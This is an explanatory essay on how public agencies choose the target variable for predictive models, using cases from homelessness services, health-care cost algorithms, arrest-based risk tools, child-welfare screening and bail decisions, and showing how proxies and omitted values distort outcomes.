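# What a government model's target variable leaves out, and how to audit for it

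## How a policy goal becomes a target variable

Public agencies use predictive models to help decide whom to house, inspect, investigate or detain. Such a model predicts one recorded event, which somebody has to choose, such as re-arrest for a court or an incorrect claim for a benefits office. Other systems optimise a quantity that staff specify, such as dollars recovered. This choice determines much of the policy, because the agency's other concerns don't affect the result unless they affect the chosen event or quantity. To audit the target, an auditor asks whether the chosen outcome serves the programme's purpose and which values it leaves out. This is separate from checking how often the model is right, or whether it errs more for one group than for another.

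### From a statute to a shelter record

Title 42 of the U.S. Code defines a person "at risk of homelessness" as someone with an income below 30 percent of the local median, too few resources to secure stable housing, and at least one further sign of trouble, such as frequent moves for economic reasons, living in someone else's home out of hardship, a notice to leave, living in a motel, severe overcrowding, or discharge from an institution. Suppose a local agency has public money to help such people. It has no records of who lives in motels or overcrowded homes, but its shelter records show who came in, who left and when. So its analysts build a model that predicts whether a household that leaves the shelter system will return within two years.

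Congress requires the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to judge local homeless services partly on whether people who leave homelessness become homeless again. HUD's guide *System Performance Measures* (2015) measures this as the share of people leaving homelessness for permanent housing who return within two years. HUD designed its measures around data that providers were already collecting, to limit the reporting burden, and it uses the results in awarding grants. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2023), Kube, Das and Fowler trained a model on much the same outcome, using the records of 13,940 households in one metropolitan area.

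Each step of this chain leaves some people out. A family sleeping at a cousin's flat meets the legal definition of risk, but it can't be counted as returning to a shelter if it has never used one. This excludes a large group. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about half of the tenants who became homeless after an eviction filing had never been homeless before, according to *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024).

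Measuring homelessness through records misses people who sleep in a car and contact nobody. It can also miss people who ask for a bed and don't get one. Kube and colleagues could see this because the area they studied kept a log of calls to a homeless hotline. Of the 3,987 households they counted as re-entering, 1,921 had called for help and had not received another placement by the end of the two years, mostly because services were unavailable. An agency with only placement records would have put the re-entry rate at about 15 percent instead of 28.6, and its rate would appear to improve if its shelters ran out of beds.

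Because of the time limit, a household that comes back in month 25 counts as a success. The outcome is also yes or no, so one night in a shelter counts the same as nine months.

These gaps also make the official statistics harder to interpret. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *National Summary of Homeless System Performance 2019-2023* (2024) puts recorded returns within 24 months at 19.8 percent in 2019, 16.5 percent in 2022 and 18.7 percent in 2023. Those rates don't show how much of the dip came from people staying housed and how much from people staying away from services or failing to get into them.

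### How analysts train the model

The *policy goal* is what lawmakers or officials want a law or programme to achieve, stated in ordinary words, such as "people at risk of homelessness should keep a home." A *construct* is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, here a household's housing instability. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, such as a return to homeless services. The *target variable*, or label, is the recorded outcome that analysts train the model to predict, here 1 if the household returns within two years and 0 if it does not. The same column of data is often both a proxy, because it stands in for the construct, and the target, because the model is trained to predict it.

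Training starts from a table of past cases. Each row is a household. Most columns hold features, the facts known when the household first arrived; Kube and colleagues used 35, among them age, monthly income, veteran status and the number of calls to the hotline. One more column holds the label. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that turns the features into a number close to the label. In the usual form, it looks for the rule *f* that makes this average as small as possible:

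(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of households, xᵢ is the list of features for household i, yᵢ is its label, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between prediction and label. The analysts keep some households out of the training data and test the finished rule on them.

The formula measures how good a prediction is only by comparing it with yᵢ. If a family spent the winter in a car but the family's label is 0, the formula penalizes the algorithm for predicting trouble.

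For a new household, the trained model produces a *score*, here an estimated probability of return. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 in 100 households with a score of 0.4 will return. The *threshold* is the score at which the agency acts. Vajiac and colleagues scored tenants facing eviction on their chance of using homelessness services within 12 months, and put the 100 highest on a list for rental assistance. They chose 100 because the county had the budget to help about that many people a month. A richer county would have set a lower threshold with the same model.

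The *objective* is the quantity a system is built or told to make as large or as small as possible. In training, that is the prediction error. An agency that uses predictions to hand out services takes on another objective as well. Kube and colleagues had a computer assign households to four kinds of service so as to minimise the expected number of re-entries:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability that household i returns if it gets service j, and xᵢⱼ is now 1 if it gets that service and 0 if it doesn't. A *constraint* is a condition that every decision must meet, even if that makes the objective worse. Two constraints applied from the start. Every household gets exactly one service, and no service takes more households than it has room for.

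The new assignment lowered expected re-entries from 2,855 to 2,611, out of 10,043 households. It also moved 21 percent of households into a service where their predicted chance of returning was higher than in the service they had actually received. The expected total does not account for which households become more likely to return. When the researchers added a constraint that no household's probability could rise by more than five percentage points, the predicted total barely changed.

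### Accurate on the target, wrong about the goal

An ordinary accuracy test will not catch a bad target because, as *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) explains, the test cases usually get their labels by the same process as the training cases. If families turned away from full shelters are labeled 0 in the training data, they are also labeled 0 in the test data, and the test counts low scores for them as correct.

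How many people a proxy label misses varies from place to place. Vajiac and colleagues call the use of homelessness services "just a proxy", since it misses people who are couch surfing or sleeping on the street. They consider this less of a concern in Allegheny County, where winters are cold and a one-day count found 83 percent of homeless people in shelters. A 12-month label always includes a winter, when the cold drives more people into shelters. The same label would miss far more people in a warm city.

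Even with a tolerable proxy, a good overall result can hide a failure on part of the goal. The Allegheny model was about ten times better than an approximation of the county's first-come, first-served list at identifying people who would go on to use homelessness services. Of these people, it identified 55 percent of those who had been homeless before and 4 percent of those who had not. A county trying to prevent first-time homelessness would have little use for the model, but the overall result would not show this.

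A model can also predict who is in trouble without identifying who can be helped. A household near the top of the list may need psychiatric care far more than a rent payment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that deployed systems can predict well and still fail to improve anyone's outcomes. One of its cases is Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on student success.

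### Who picks the target

In the homelessness example, Congress wrote the criterion, HUD picked the two years and the data source, and analysts decided whether a phone call counted as a return. Each could have chosen differently. Santa Clara County in California faced a similar problem. Its Silicon Valley Triage Tool predicts which homeless people will become high-cost users of public services in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, grant that this may be defensible, because high cost may go with high need and the savings could pay for housing others. But young people, who cost little now and may suffer for longer, could end up low on the list. If officials have not decided beforehand whom to prioritize, the people who build the model make that decision.

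A vendor often chooses the target variable. Levy and colleagues note that American agencies must often keep records of their reasoning and involve the public when they make substantive policy decisions, but procurement is often exempt from those duties. The available data also affect the choice. When analysts modelled fire-station closures in New York City, they used response time because deaths and property damage were too rare and too dependent on outside factors to work with. Lieutenants could measure response time with a stopwatch, but uncooperative firefighters fudged the readings.

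The data can also influence the policy. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* reports Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi's case study of Peru's system for targeting welfare to households. They argue that AI can reshape how governments define both a social problem and who deserves support.

Researchers call this work problem formulation, and the close empirical study of it starts with Passi and Barocas. One of the two spent six months as a data scientist inside an American e-commerce company, taking notes and interviewing colleagues. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. The obvious proxy was the dealers' own past decisions, but few dealers shared them. So the team turned to credit scores, which it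 held for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. People in the market believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined "quality" as a credit score above 500. Many of the leads fell in a range that straddled 500, the model did little better than chance on them, and the company eventually halted the project.

Each substitution looked like a technical fix but also changed who would benefit. Using dealers' past decisions to match them with leads would give most applicants some chance, but it would repeat any prejudices the dealers had. The 500 cut-off might push dealers towards people they had previously ignored, but it would exclude everyone below it, including people dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas found that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of these choices and based them mainly on cost, available data and business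 needs.

One company's failed project is thin evidence for a general pattern. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, widened the base with interviews of 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The interviewees weighed five criteria when they built a target:

- validity, meaning whether the target captures the intended construct
- simplicity
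- predictability, meaning how well a model can predict the target
- portability to other places and institutions
- the resources it would take to build and maintain

Validity was the criterion interviewees compromised on, whereas several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The re-entry model of Kube and colleagues, at 0.75, would pass. No comparable number exists for whether re-entry was the right thing to predict, and Guerdan and colleagues suspect that this is why interviewees were stricter about performance than about validity.

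One way the data scientists reworked a failed target was to swap it for another. A researcher who wanted to predict health complications of diabetes began with cardiovascular disease, found it hard to predict, and changed to a measure of kidney function that was closely tied to the biomarkers already in the data. This was easier to predict, partly because the model's inputs and target overlapped. The researcher accepted the overlap because the project was a demonstration of a method, but would have been stricter in a clinic. Others borrowed targets from earlier projects, including one who defined college success as a grade average above 3.0. Rather than compromise, one interviewee dropped a model for coeliac disease that predicted test results accurately, after realising that the tested patients had already looked ill to their doctors, unlike the general patients the model was meant for.

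All 15 interviewees gave industry or academic affiliations, and none worked in government. Public bodies have legal duties and outside scrutiny that might make their standards stricter, so the interviews can't be taken as a description of a housing department. Still, HUD gives reasons for its measures similar to those the interviewees gave, saying that the measures use data already collected and spare local staff more reporting.

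### Three ways to leave a value out

An *omitted value* is something the public body has reason to care about but that does not affect the objective. A value can be omitted in three ways, which need different remedies.

The target may measure the goal badly, as when a family turned away from a full shelter counts as a success. If the mismatch is larger for some groups than for others, the resulting error is called label choice bias. Better records can help. For instance, adding hotline calls to the label captured 1,921 households it had missed.

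The target may instead measure one goal well and ignore the rest. Even if the agency recorded every return to homelessness without error, its model would give no weight to whether a placement was safe or whether the children could stay at their school. To include these goals, someone would have to decide how much each should count.

The value may also be procedural, meaning that it concerns how officials reach a decision rather than the outcome. A household that the agency refuses may be owed notice, reasons and a hearing, but it can end the two years with the same label whether it receives all of them or none.

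## When the target is a poor measure of the goal

If a shelter record shows a family as housed because no bed was free, it is a bad measure of housing. It lacks *construct validity*, the extent to which a measure captures what its users intend. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had qualities such as anxiety in mind when they set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A psychologist can't compare an anxiety test with a true reading of anxiety, so they have to work out what should accompany anxiety and see whether the test scores follow that pattern.

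Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this approach to computer models in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and how it was measured. Their checks include whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, whether it tracks things it shouldn't (discriminant validity), and what happens when an institution acts on it. No single number summarizes these checks, and a measure can pass for one purpose and fail for another. For example, a hospital's bills are a good measure of what it charged but may be a poor measure of how ill its patients were.

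*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) traces label choice bias to a mismatch between the "ideal target", which a model should predict, and the proxy that it predicts instead. The playbook calls a model biased if two people with the same score have different basic needs depending on their race or another sensitive attribute. Bias can also arise when a device measures the right quantity less accurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, work less well on Black patients. The playbook team found the wrong target far more common in its work with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care, though this is a report of its experience rather than a survey.

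### How a perfect prediction can be biased

Suppose an agency wants to rank people by need. Call person i's true need Nᵢ and the recorded target Yᵢ. The record misses the truth by some error eᵢ:

Yᵢ = Nᵢ + eᵢ

Now give the agency a perfect model, whose score for each person equals Yᵢ exactly. Take two people with the same need, n. One belongs to group A, whose members all have the error a, and the other to group B, whose members all have the error b. Then:

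score in A − score in B = (n + a) − (n + b) = a − b

score − recorded target = 0 for both people

The two people have equal needs but are a − b apart in the ranking. An accuracy test measures only the quantity in the second line, which is zero.

Suppose a person in group A and a person in group B each need $10,000 of medical care. The person in group B receives all of it, but the person in group A has trouble getting appointments and receives only $8,000 worth, so a is −$2,000 and b is zero. If a programme accepts everyone with a score above $9,000, it accepts the person in group B and leaves out the person in group A. An auditor who compares error rates between the groups will find no errors in either. More data or a better algorithm won't help, because they only bring the score closer to Yᵢ.

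If a and b were equal, every score would shift by the same amount and the ranking would not change. So a small error that affects only one group can distort a ranking more than a large error that affects everyone equally.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case comes from American health care. Health systems buy software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted a patient's future health care costs.

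The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. The records included the software's scores, costs, diagnoses and test results, so the researchers could compare patients' scores with their health. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

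The software predicted costs accurately for both groups. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them when they were ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. This difference is a − b in the formula above.

To see how much the gap mattered, the researchers replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until patients near the cutoff were equally ill in both groups. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

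The second figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers already knew how ill everyone was, so hospitals can't expect to reach it just by training on a new label. It also relies on a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, which is another proxy. People with poor access to care are probably diagnosed less often, and if so, the count understates the gap.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers then worked. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which cut the bias by more than 80 percent on one measure.

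*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a standard validity test would not have caught the problem, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is right if the tester is checking whether cost measures the use of care. A tester checking whether it measures need would compare cost with some other sign of illness, as the 2019 researchers did, and would see the gap. Whether the test catches the problem therefore depends on someone first stating what the model is supposed to measure.

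### If the purpose is to save money

A health system might reply that it runs the programme to save money, so cost is what it wants to predict. This reply holds if the system only wants to forecast next year's spending and set a budget. Spending is then the construct, and the bills measure it directly, so the model has no label choice bias even if unequal access to care affected those bills.

Even if the only goal is to save money, though, total cost is the wrong target for a care programme, which saves money only by changing what happens to a patient. The relevant quantity is the patient's cost without the programme minus the cost with it. For example, a dialysis patient's care might cost $90,000 a year whether or not a nurse phones every week, while an asthma patient's care might cost $20,000, half of it for emergency admissions that the nurse could prevent. A ranking by cost puts the dialysis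 patient first, although the programme would save nothing there, and may place the asthma patient too low to be enrolled, losing a possible saving of $10,000.

Avoidable cost, such as spending on emergency visits and preventable hospital stays, is closer to the goal than total cost, and the choice of target affects who gets help. When the 2019 researchers trained new models on different targets, Black patients made up about 14 percent of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target, 21 percent with avoidable cost, and 27 percent with chronic conditions.

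Even if the health system could measure savings perfectly, a model trained to predict them could still give a low rank to patients who have gone without care, because they may cost more once a programme finds their untreated illnesses. The target would be a valid measure of the goal, so a critic would have to object to the goal itself and argue that a care programme should do more than save money. Better measurement won't resolve that disagreement about values.

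An auditor therefore needs to know the real purpose, and shouldn't just accept the one an institution declares after someone finds a problem. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a health team calls the software a "risk engine". The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts one year's spending, and asks what decision it supports. The team uses it to enrol patients whose health is likely to get worse, so the right target is health need. Public agencies have less room to redefine a purpose afterwards, because a statute or a programme's rules usually state it.

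### Arrests and offences

Courts and parole boards want to know whether a person will commit another offence, but the risk assessment tools they use predict whether police will arrest that person within some period after release. An arrest stands in for an offence, much as a benefit error often stands in for fraud.

Critics usually worry that police arrest members of racial minorities more readily, so that arrests overstate their offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) says there is ample evidence of this for drug and traffic offences. Many researchers have treated arrests for violent crime as a fairer measure, since police have less discretion over them. The paper tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim,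 each recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For violent crime, Black offenders were less likely than White offenders to be arrested, the opposite of the usual concern, and geography explains most of the gap. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each city, but half of all the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis.

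Two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, might each have a 40 percent chance of committing one simple assault after release. If police arrest them at their city's usual rate, the first has about a 10 percent chance of a new arrest and the second about 22 percent. A model that estimated the chance of re-arrest perfectly would give the person in Nashville about twice the score, although both are equally likely to commit an assault.

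The type of offence has a similar effect. Police make an arrest in roughly a quarter of the recorded rapes and more than half of the aggravated assaults. A person likely to commit rape can therefore get a lower score than a person equally likely to commit an aggravated assault, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that this could lead officials to treat some sex offenders too leniently.

Testing the model against re-arrest will not reveal any of this. In the Tennessee example, about 10 in 100 people like the first will have a new arrest and about 22 in 100 like the second, as the model predicted. The same problem affects a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that a Florida county used. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than it did White defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance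 of re-arrest for both groups. Both sides treated recorded outcomes as the truth. Fogliato and colleagues add that developers who even out a model's errors on re-arrest across groups, without knowing how arrests relate to offences, may make its errors on actual offending worse.

The model's inputs have the same flaw. Prior arrests are a standard feature in these tools, and people who live where police make few arrests tend to have few on record. The same policing practices therefore affect both the feature and the label, which can make a model look better than it is.

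When the target is a proxy for the true outcome, adding a feature to a model can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that developers should leave out a feature, even if it improves predictions of the proxy, when its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs after holding the other features fixed. For example, a heavily policed neighbourhood might have many arrests for its level of crime. A model that includes neighbourhood as a feature will then predict arrests better but may predict offences worse.

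Analysts can't correct the label with the FBI data, which covers only incidents that police knew about. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. Some police forces may also leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would account for part of the difference between places. When Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with a statistical model, the direction of the effect changed depending on which incidents they included, so an analyst would have no single correction to apply.

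### A target that records the agency's own decisions

A court that uses predictions of arrest is at least using predictions about what the police will do, but a child protection agency may be using predictions about its own actions. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built it, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein. When somebody reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches county records on everyone named in the report, including jail, court and earlier child welfare records, and gives each child in the household a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees at most the highest score. If that score is above 17, the default is to investigate, unless all the children are older teenagers,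 and a supervisor must approve any other decision. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse whatever the score.

The target of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is whether a court orders the child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024) described the tool as estimating the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal. But Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The tool uses removal as a proxy for the construct, harm. In October 2026, the page described the tool as in use.

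A child is removed only after somebody reports the family, a screener opens an investigation, an investigator concludes that the child is unsafe, and a judge agrees. The target is 0 for a child whose parents hurt them in secret, and for a child who was in danger until the county found help for the family. It is 1 for a child whom a judge removed by mistake.

These errors may differ by race. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny County's courts and caseworkers behave in a similar way, removal overstates the danger to Black children, and a model that predicts removal perfectly will rank them too high. The Michigan researchers also had to use a proxy, though, measuring future maltreatment by whether the agency opened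 another investigation within six months.

The tool can also affect its own target. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation makes a removal more likely. In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the tool's design, Gerchick and colleagues ask what "accuracy" can mean when the tool helps cause the outcome used to measure it. This effect could not have shaped the version they audited, because the developers had trained it on reports from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. It could affect any version trained on later records, and any test that uses them.

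The county gave the auditors its data, with about 800 variables per record, and the weights of several versions of the model. When the auditors retrained the model without its information on juvenile probation, its score on the developers' measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell to the same figure when they took out every feature that marks a family permanently, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail. The developers could have left out either set of features while barely lowering their own score. But that score measures how well the model predicts removals, so it can't show which version better identifies children in danger.

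The auditors also found that the developers had tested and reported the tool's accuracy child by child, while the county acted on the highest score in the household. Under the household rule, the tool would have marked 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households as high risk. Family size did not explain the difference. The auditors asked the county for comment twice but had received none when they published. Their figures are for a version of the tool that the county has since replaced, although they believe several of its design choices remain.

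*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), co-written by two of the tool's developers, defends its record on race using 79,725 neglect reports from before and after its introduction. Beforehand, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved White children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the racial gap in removals within three months by about half, although that estimate is less certain. These results compare the tool with screeners working on their own, and a tool with a flawed target can still be fairer than the people it advises.

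The paper's evidence that children became safer is weaker. The researchers count a case as missed if a screener closed the report and a child from the household entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22 percent for White children and 11 percent for Black children. But the tool is designed to send investigators to the families whose children are most likely to enter foster care. If it does this at all well, fewer children will enter foster care after a closed report, whether or not removing them was justified.

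Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their definition assumes children are removed from home only when someone has truly mistreated them. They argue that the tool probably didn't change how often removals are mistaken, so the trend over time is still informative. That is reasonable for a before-and-after comparison, since a constant error largely cancels out, but an error that differs between groups would still distort the ranking in every year.

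An earlier evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), has a similar limitation. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

Better evidence comes from records the agency doesn't make. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared the scores with hospital records in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Children with the highest predicted risk of removal had more hospital visits for injuries, including injuries from abuse, than children with low scores. Cronbach and Meehl had this kind of check in mind, and it supports removal as a rough measure of danger. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether removal is an equally good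 measure for every group, since Black and White children with the same score could still face different dangers.

Two experiments elsewhere support the same conclusion. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave child protection workers access to a risk score for randomly chosen reports, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries as a result. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial with 4,752 referred children in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign of a wider racial gap. Part of the fall may be because children in foster care no longer live in the home that people were reporting.

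### What caseworkers do with the score

A bad target does less damage if staff recognise its limits. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Douglas County, Colorado, where the same Auckland research centre helped build a similar tool. The tool predicts whether a child will live outside the home within two years. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county gave some randomly chosen teams access to the scores.

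The caseworkers discussed each report before looking at the score. If the score matched their judgment, they moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained it away. The researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions overall, and only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In both, the score led caseworkers to take a concern more seriously.

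Some of the caseworkers' explanations were sound criticisms of the model, which used past records but no information from the current report. One caseworker, discussing a child whose mother had injured them in a fight, guessed that without the family's earlier history the score would have been 1. Another expected a child to score as likely to enter foster care simply because she had been there before. The caseworkers wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, but the model predicted whether the child would enter foster care. Other explanations were guesses. Several caseworkers thought parents' criminal records raised the score, although this tool did not use them.

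The meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, so habits may have changed since. The rules were also looser than in Allegheny County, where a high score triggers an investigation unless a supervisor objects. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool's effects were concentrated among high-scoring families. A flaw in the target would therefore affect many more decisions in Allegheny County than in Douglas County, where caseworkers mostly kept to their earlier decisions.

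## When a good measure leaves other values out

Better records would fix some of these problems. If Allegheny County could see every injury and every case of neglect, its label would match harm to children exactly, and its model would rank children by how much danger they were really in. The county would still have to decide how many families to investigate. If preventing harm to children were the only goal, it would never have a reason to stop, because one more investigation might always uncover something. But investigations also frighten parents who have done nothing wrong and take up caseworkers' time, and an objective based only on harm to children leaves out both effects.

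Such a cost is an *omitted payoff*, a consequence of a decision that the decision-maker cares about but that the objective leaves out.

### Why a stronger optimiser can do more damage

Imagine a benefits office with two plans for recovering overpayments. Plan A would recover $1,000,000 and wrongly cut off nobody. Plan B would recover $1,010,000 but wrongly cut off 500 people. Almost any official who saw both plans would choose A. A system built to maximise dollars recovered will choose B, because the extra $10,000 is the only difference that affects its objective. A cruder system might never have found plan B, so a better optimiser can leave the office worse off.

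The omission does harm only because the plans differ in the value left out. If both plans wrongly cut off 500 people, the office could ignore those people and still pick the better plan, though it would misjudge how good that plan was. Omitting a value is most dangerous when the actions that score best on the target also damage that value. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) points out that the safest car is one that never leaves the garage. A manufacturer that cared only about safety would therefore build cars that don't move.

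Laufer and colleagues distinguish between careless and deliberate omissions of a value. An omission is careless if the designer fails to think through the consequences of a choice, and deliberate if the designer thinks them through and then ignores or conceals them. In their example, a shirt company minimises the cost of its textiles and switches to a cheaper factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the designer didn't know about the conditions and deliberate if the designer did.

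Both designers would have written the same formula, so an auditor can't tell from the model alone whether the omission was careless or underhand, and needs evidence of what the designers knew. The answer matters for deciding who is to blame, and a designer who knew may be using the optimisation to disguise a decision that would be hard to defend openly. An omission can also be neither careless nor underhand, as when officials consider a value, leave it out because they have no data on it, and publish their reason. The value still has no effect on the result in that case.

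### Three defendants and two cells

Bail decisions make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a court has room to detain two of three defendants before trial, and a model predicts exactly how likely each is to miss court. A missed date does 20 units of harm to everyone else, through lost time and delayed justice. Detention also harms the defendants, some more than others.

| Defendant | Chance of missing court | Expected cost of a missed date | Cost of detention to the defendant | Net gain from detention |
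|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 25% | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Third | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the objective is to prevent missed dates, the court detains the first and second defendants. This averts 6 + 5 = 11 units of expected harm but imposes 2 + 9 = 11 units on those two defendants, so there is no net benefit. If the objective also includes the loss of liberty, the court should use the same perfect predictions but detain a person only when the fifth column is positive. That selects the first and third defendants, averting 8 units of harm and imposing 3.

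The argument for counting liberty is less clear once one considers why the third defendant has so little to lose. This person may have no job, lease or children at home, while the second defendant has all three. The court would then jail someone with a 10 percent chance of missing court and release someone with a 25 percent chance, because detention would disrupt the first person's life less. Many people would find that worse than the original rule. It makes poverty and isolation reasons for detention, and a defendant can't do much about either before the hearing. It would also favour anyone whose lawyer could document a job and a family.

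One reply is to count the same loss of liberty for everyone. Using the table's average of 4 units, detention gains 2 for the first defendant, gains 1 for the second and loses 2 for the third, so the court again detains the two riskiest people. This protects the third defendant, but only by ignoring how much the second stands to lose. Another reply is to add a constraint that forbids detention below some level of risk. If the minimum were 20 percent and the court still counted each person's actual loss, it would detain only the first defendant, for a net gain of 4 instead of 5. The arithmetic can't settle whether the rule is worth that reduction.

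### Testing an algorithm against New York's judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied the same trade-off in real cases, using records on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history.

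A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records show outcomes only for the people judges released. A simple comparison would assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but judges may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records lack. The researchers got around this partly by comparing judges with one another. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model pick the riskiest of them for detention until missed court dates fell as much as they did under a stricter judge. The model needed roughly half the extra detention that the stricter judge had used.

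They then simulated a citywide policy in which the model ranked everyone. At the judges' own detention rate, the model would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could have detained up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no rise in missed dates. These larger figures depend on estimated outcomes for people judges had detained, so they are less certain than the comparison between judges.

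Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that the model might look better than the judges only because the test ignored other aims the judges had. They called this omitted-payoff bias and checked two main possibilities. First, judges might have worried about new crimes as well as missed court dates, whatever the law said. The simulated policy reduced re-arrests in every category the researchers examined, including violent crime. Second, judges might have been trying to avoid jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. When the researchers barred the model from raising the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population above its level under the judges, most of the gain remained.

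They also trained a second model to imitate the judges' usual decisions, and it outperformed the judges. This suggests that departing from the usual pattern, perhaps because of a defendant's manner in court, often made a judge's predictions worse.

The checks are unusually careful, but they don't cover the cost in the fourth column of the table. The researchers' basic model of a judge's aims has one cost for a missed date and another for a detention, and it assumes the detention cost is the same for every defendant. Under that assumption, the best policy is to detain the riskiest people first. Suppose a judge detains the first and third defendants in the example, which leaves an expected 0.25 missed dates. An algorithm that detained the two riskiest would cut that to 0.10, a 60 percent reduction with no more people in jail. By this test the judge has made a serious mistake, but the judge's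 choice is better by 5 units once the defendants' own losses are counted.

This probably doesn't explain all of the gap in New York, because judges see each defendant for a few minutes and would have to be good at estimating how much detention would harm each one. But the records can't rule it out as part of the explanation. A city that cares about liberty at all therefore has a reason to use some of the model's gain to detain fewer people, instead of using all of it to reduce missed court dates.

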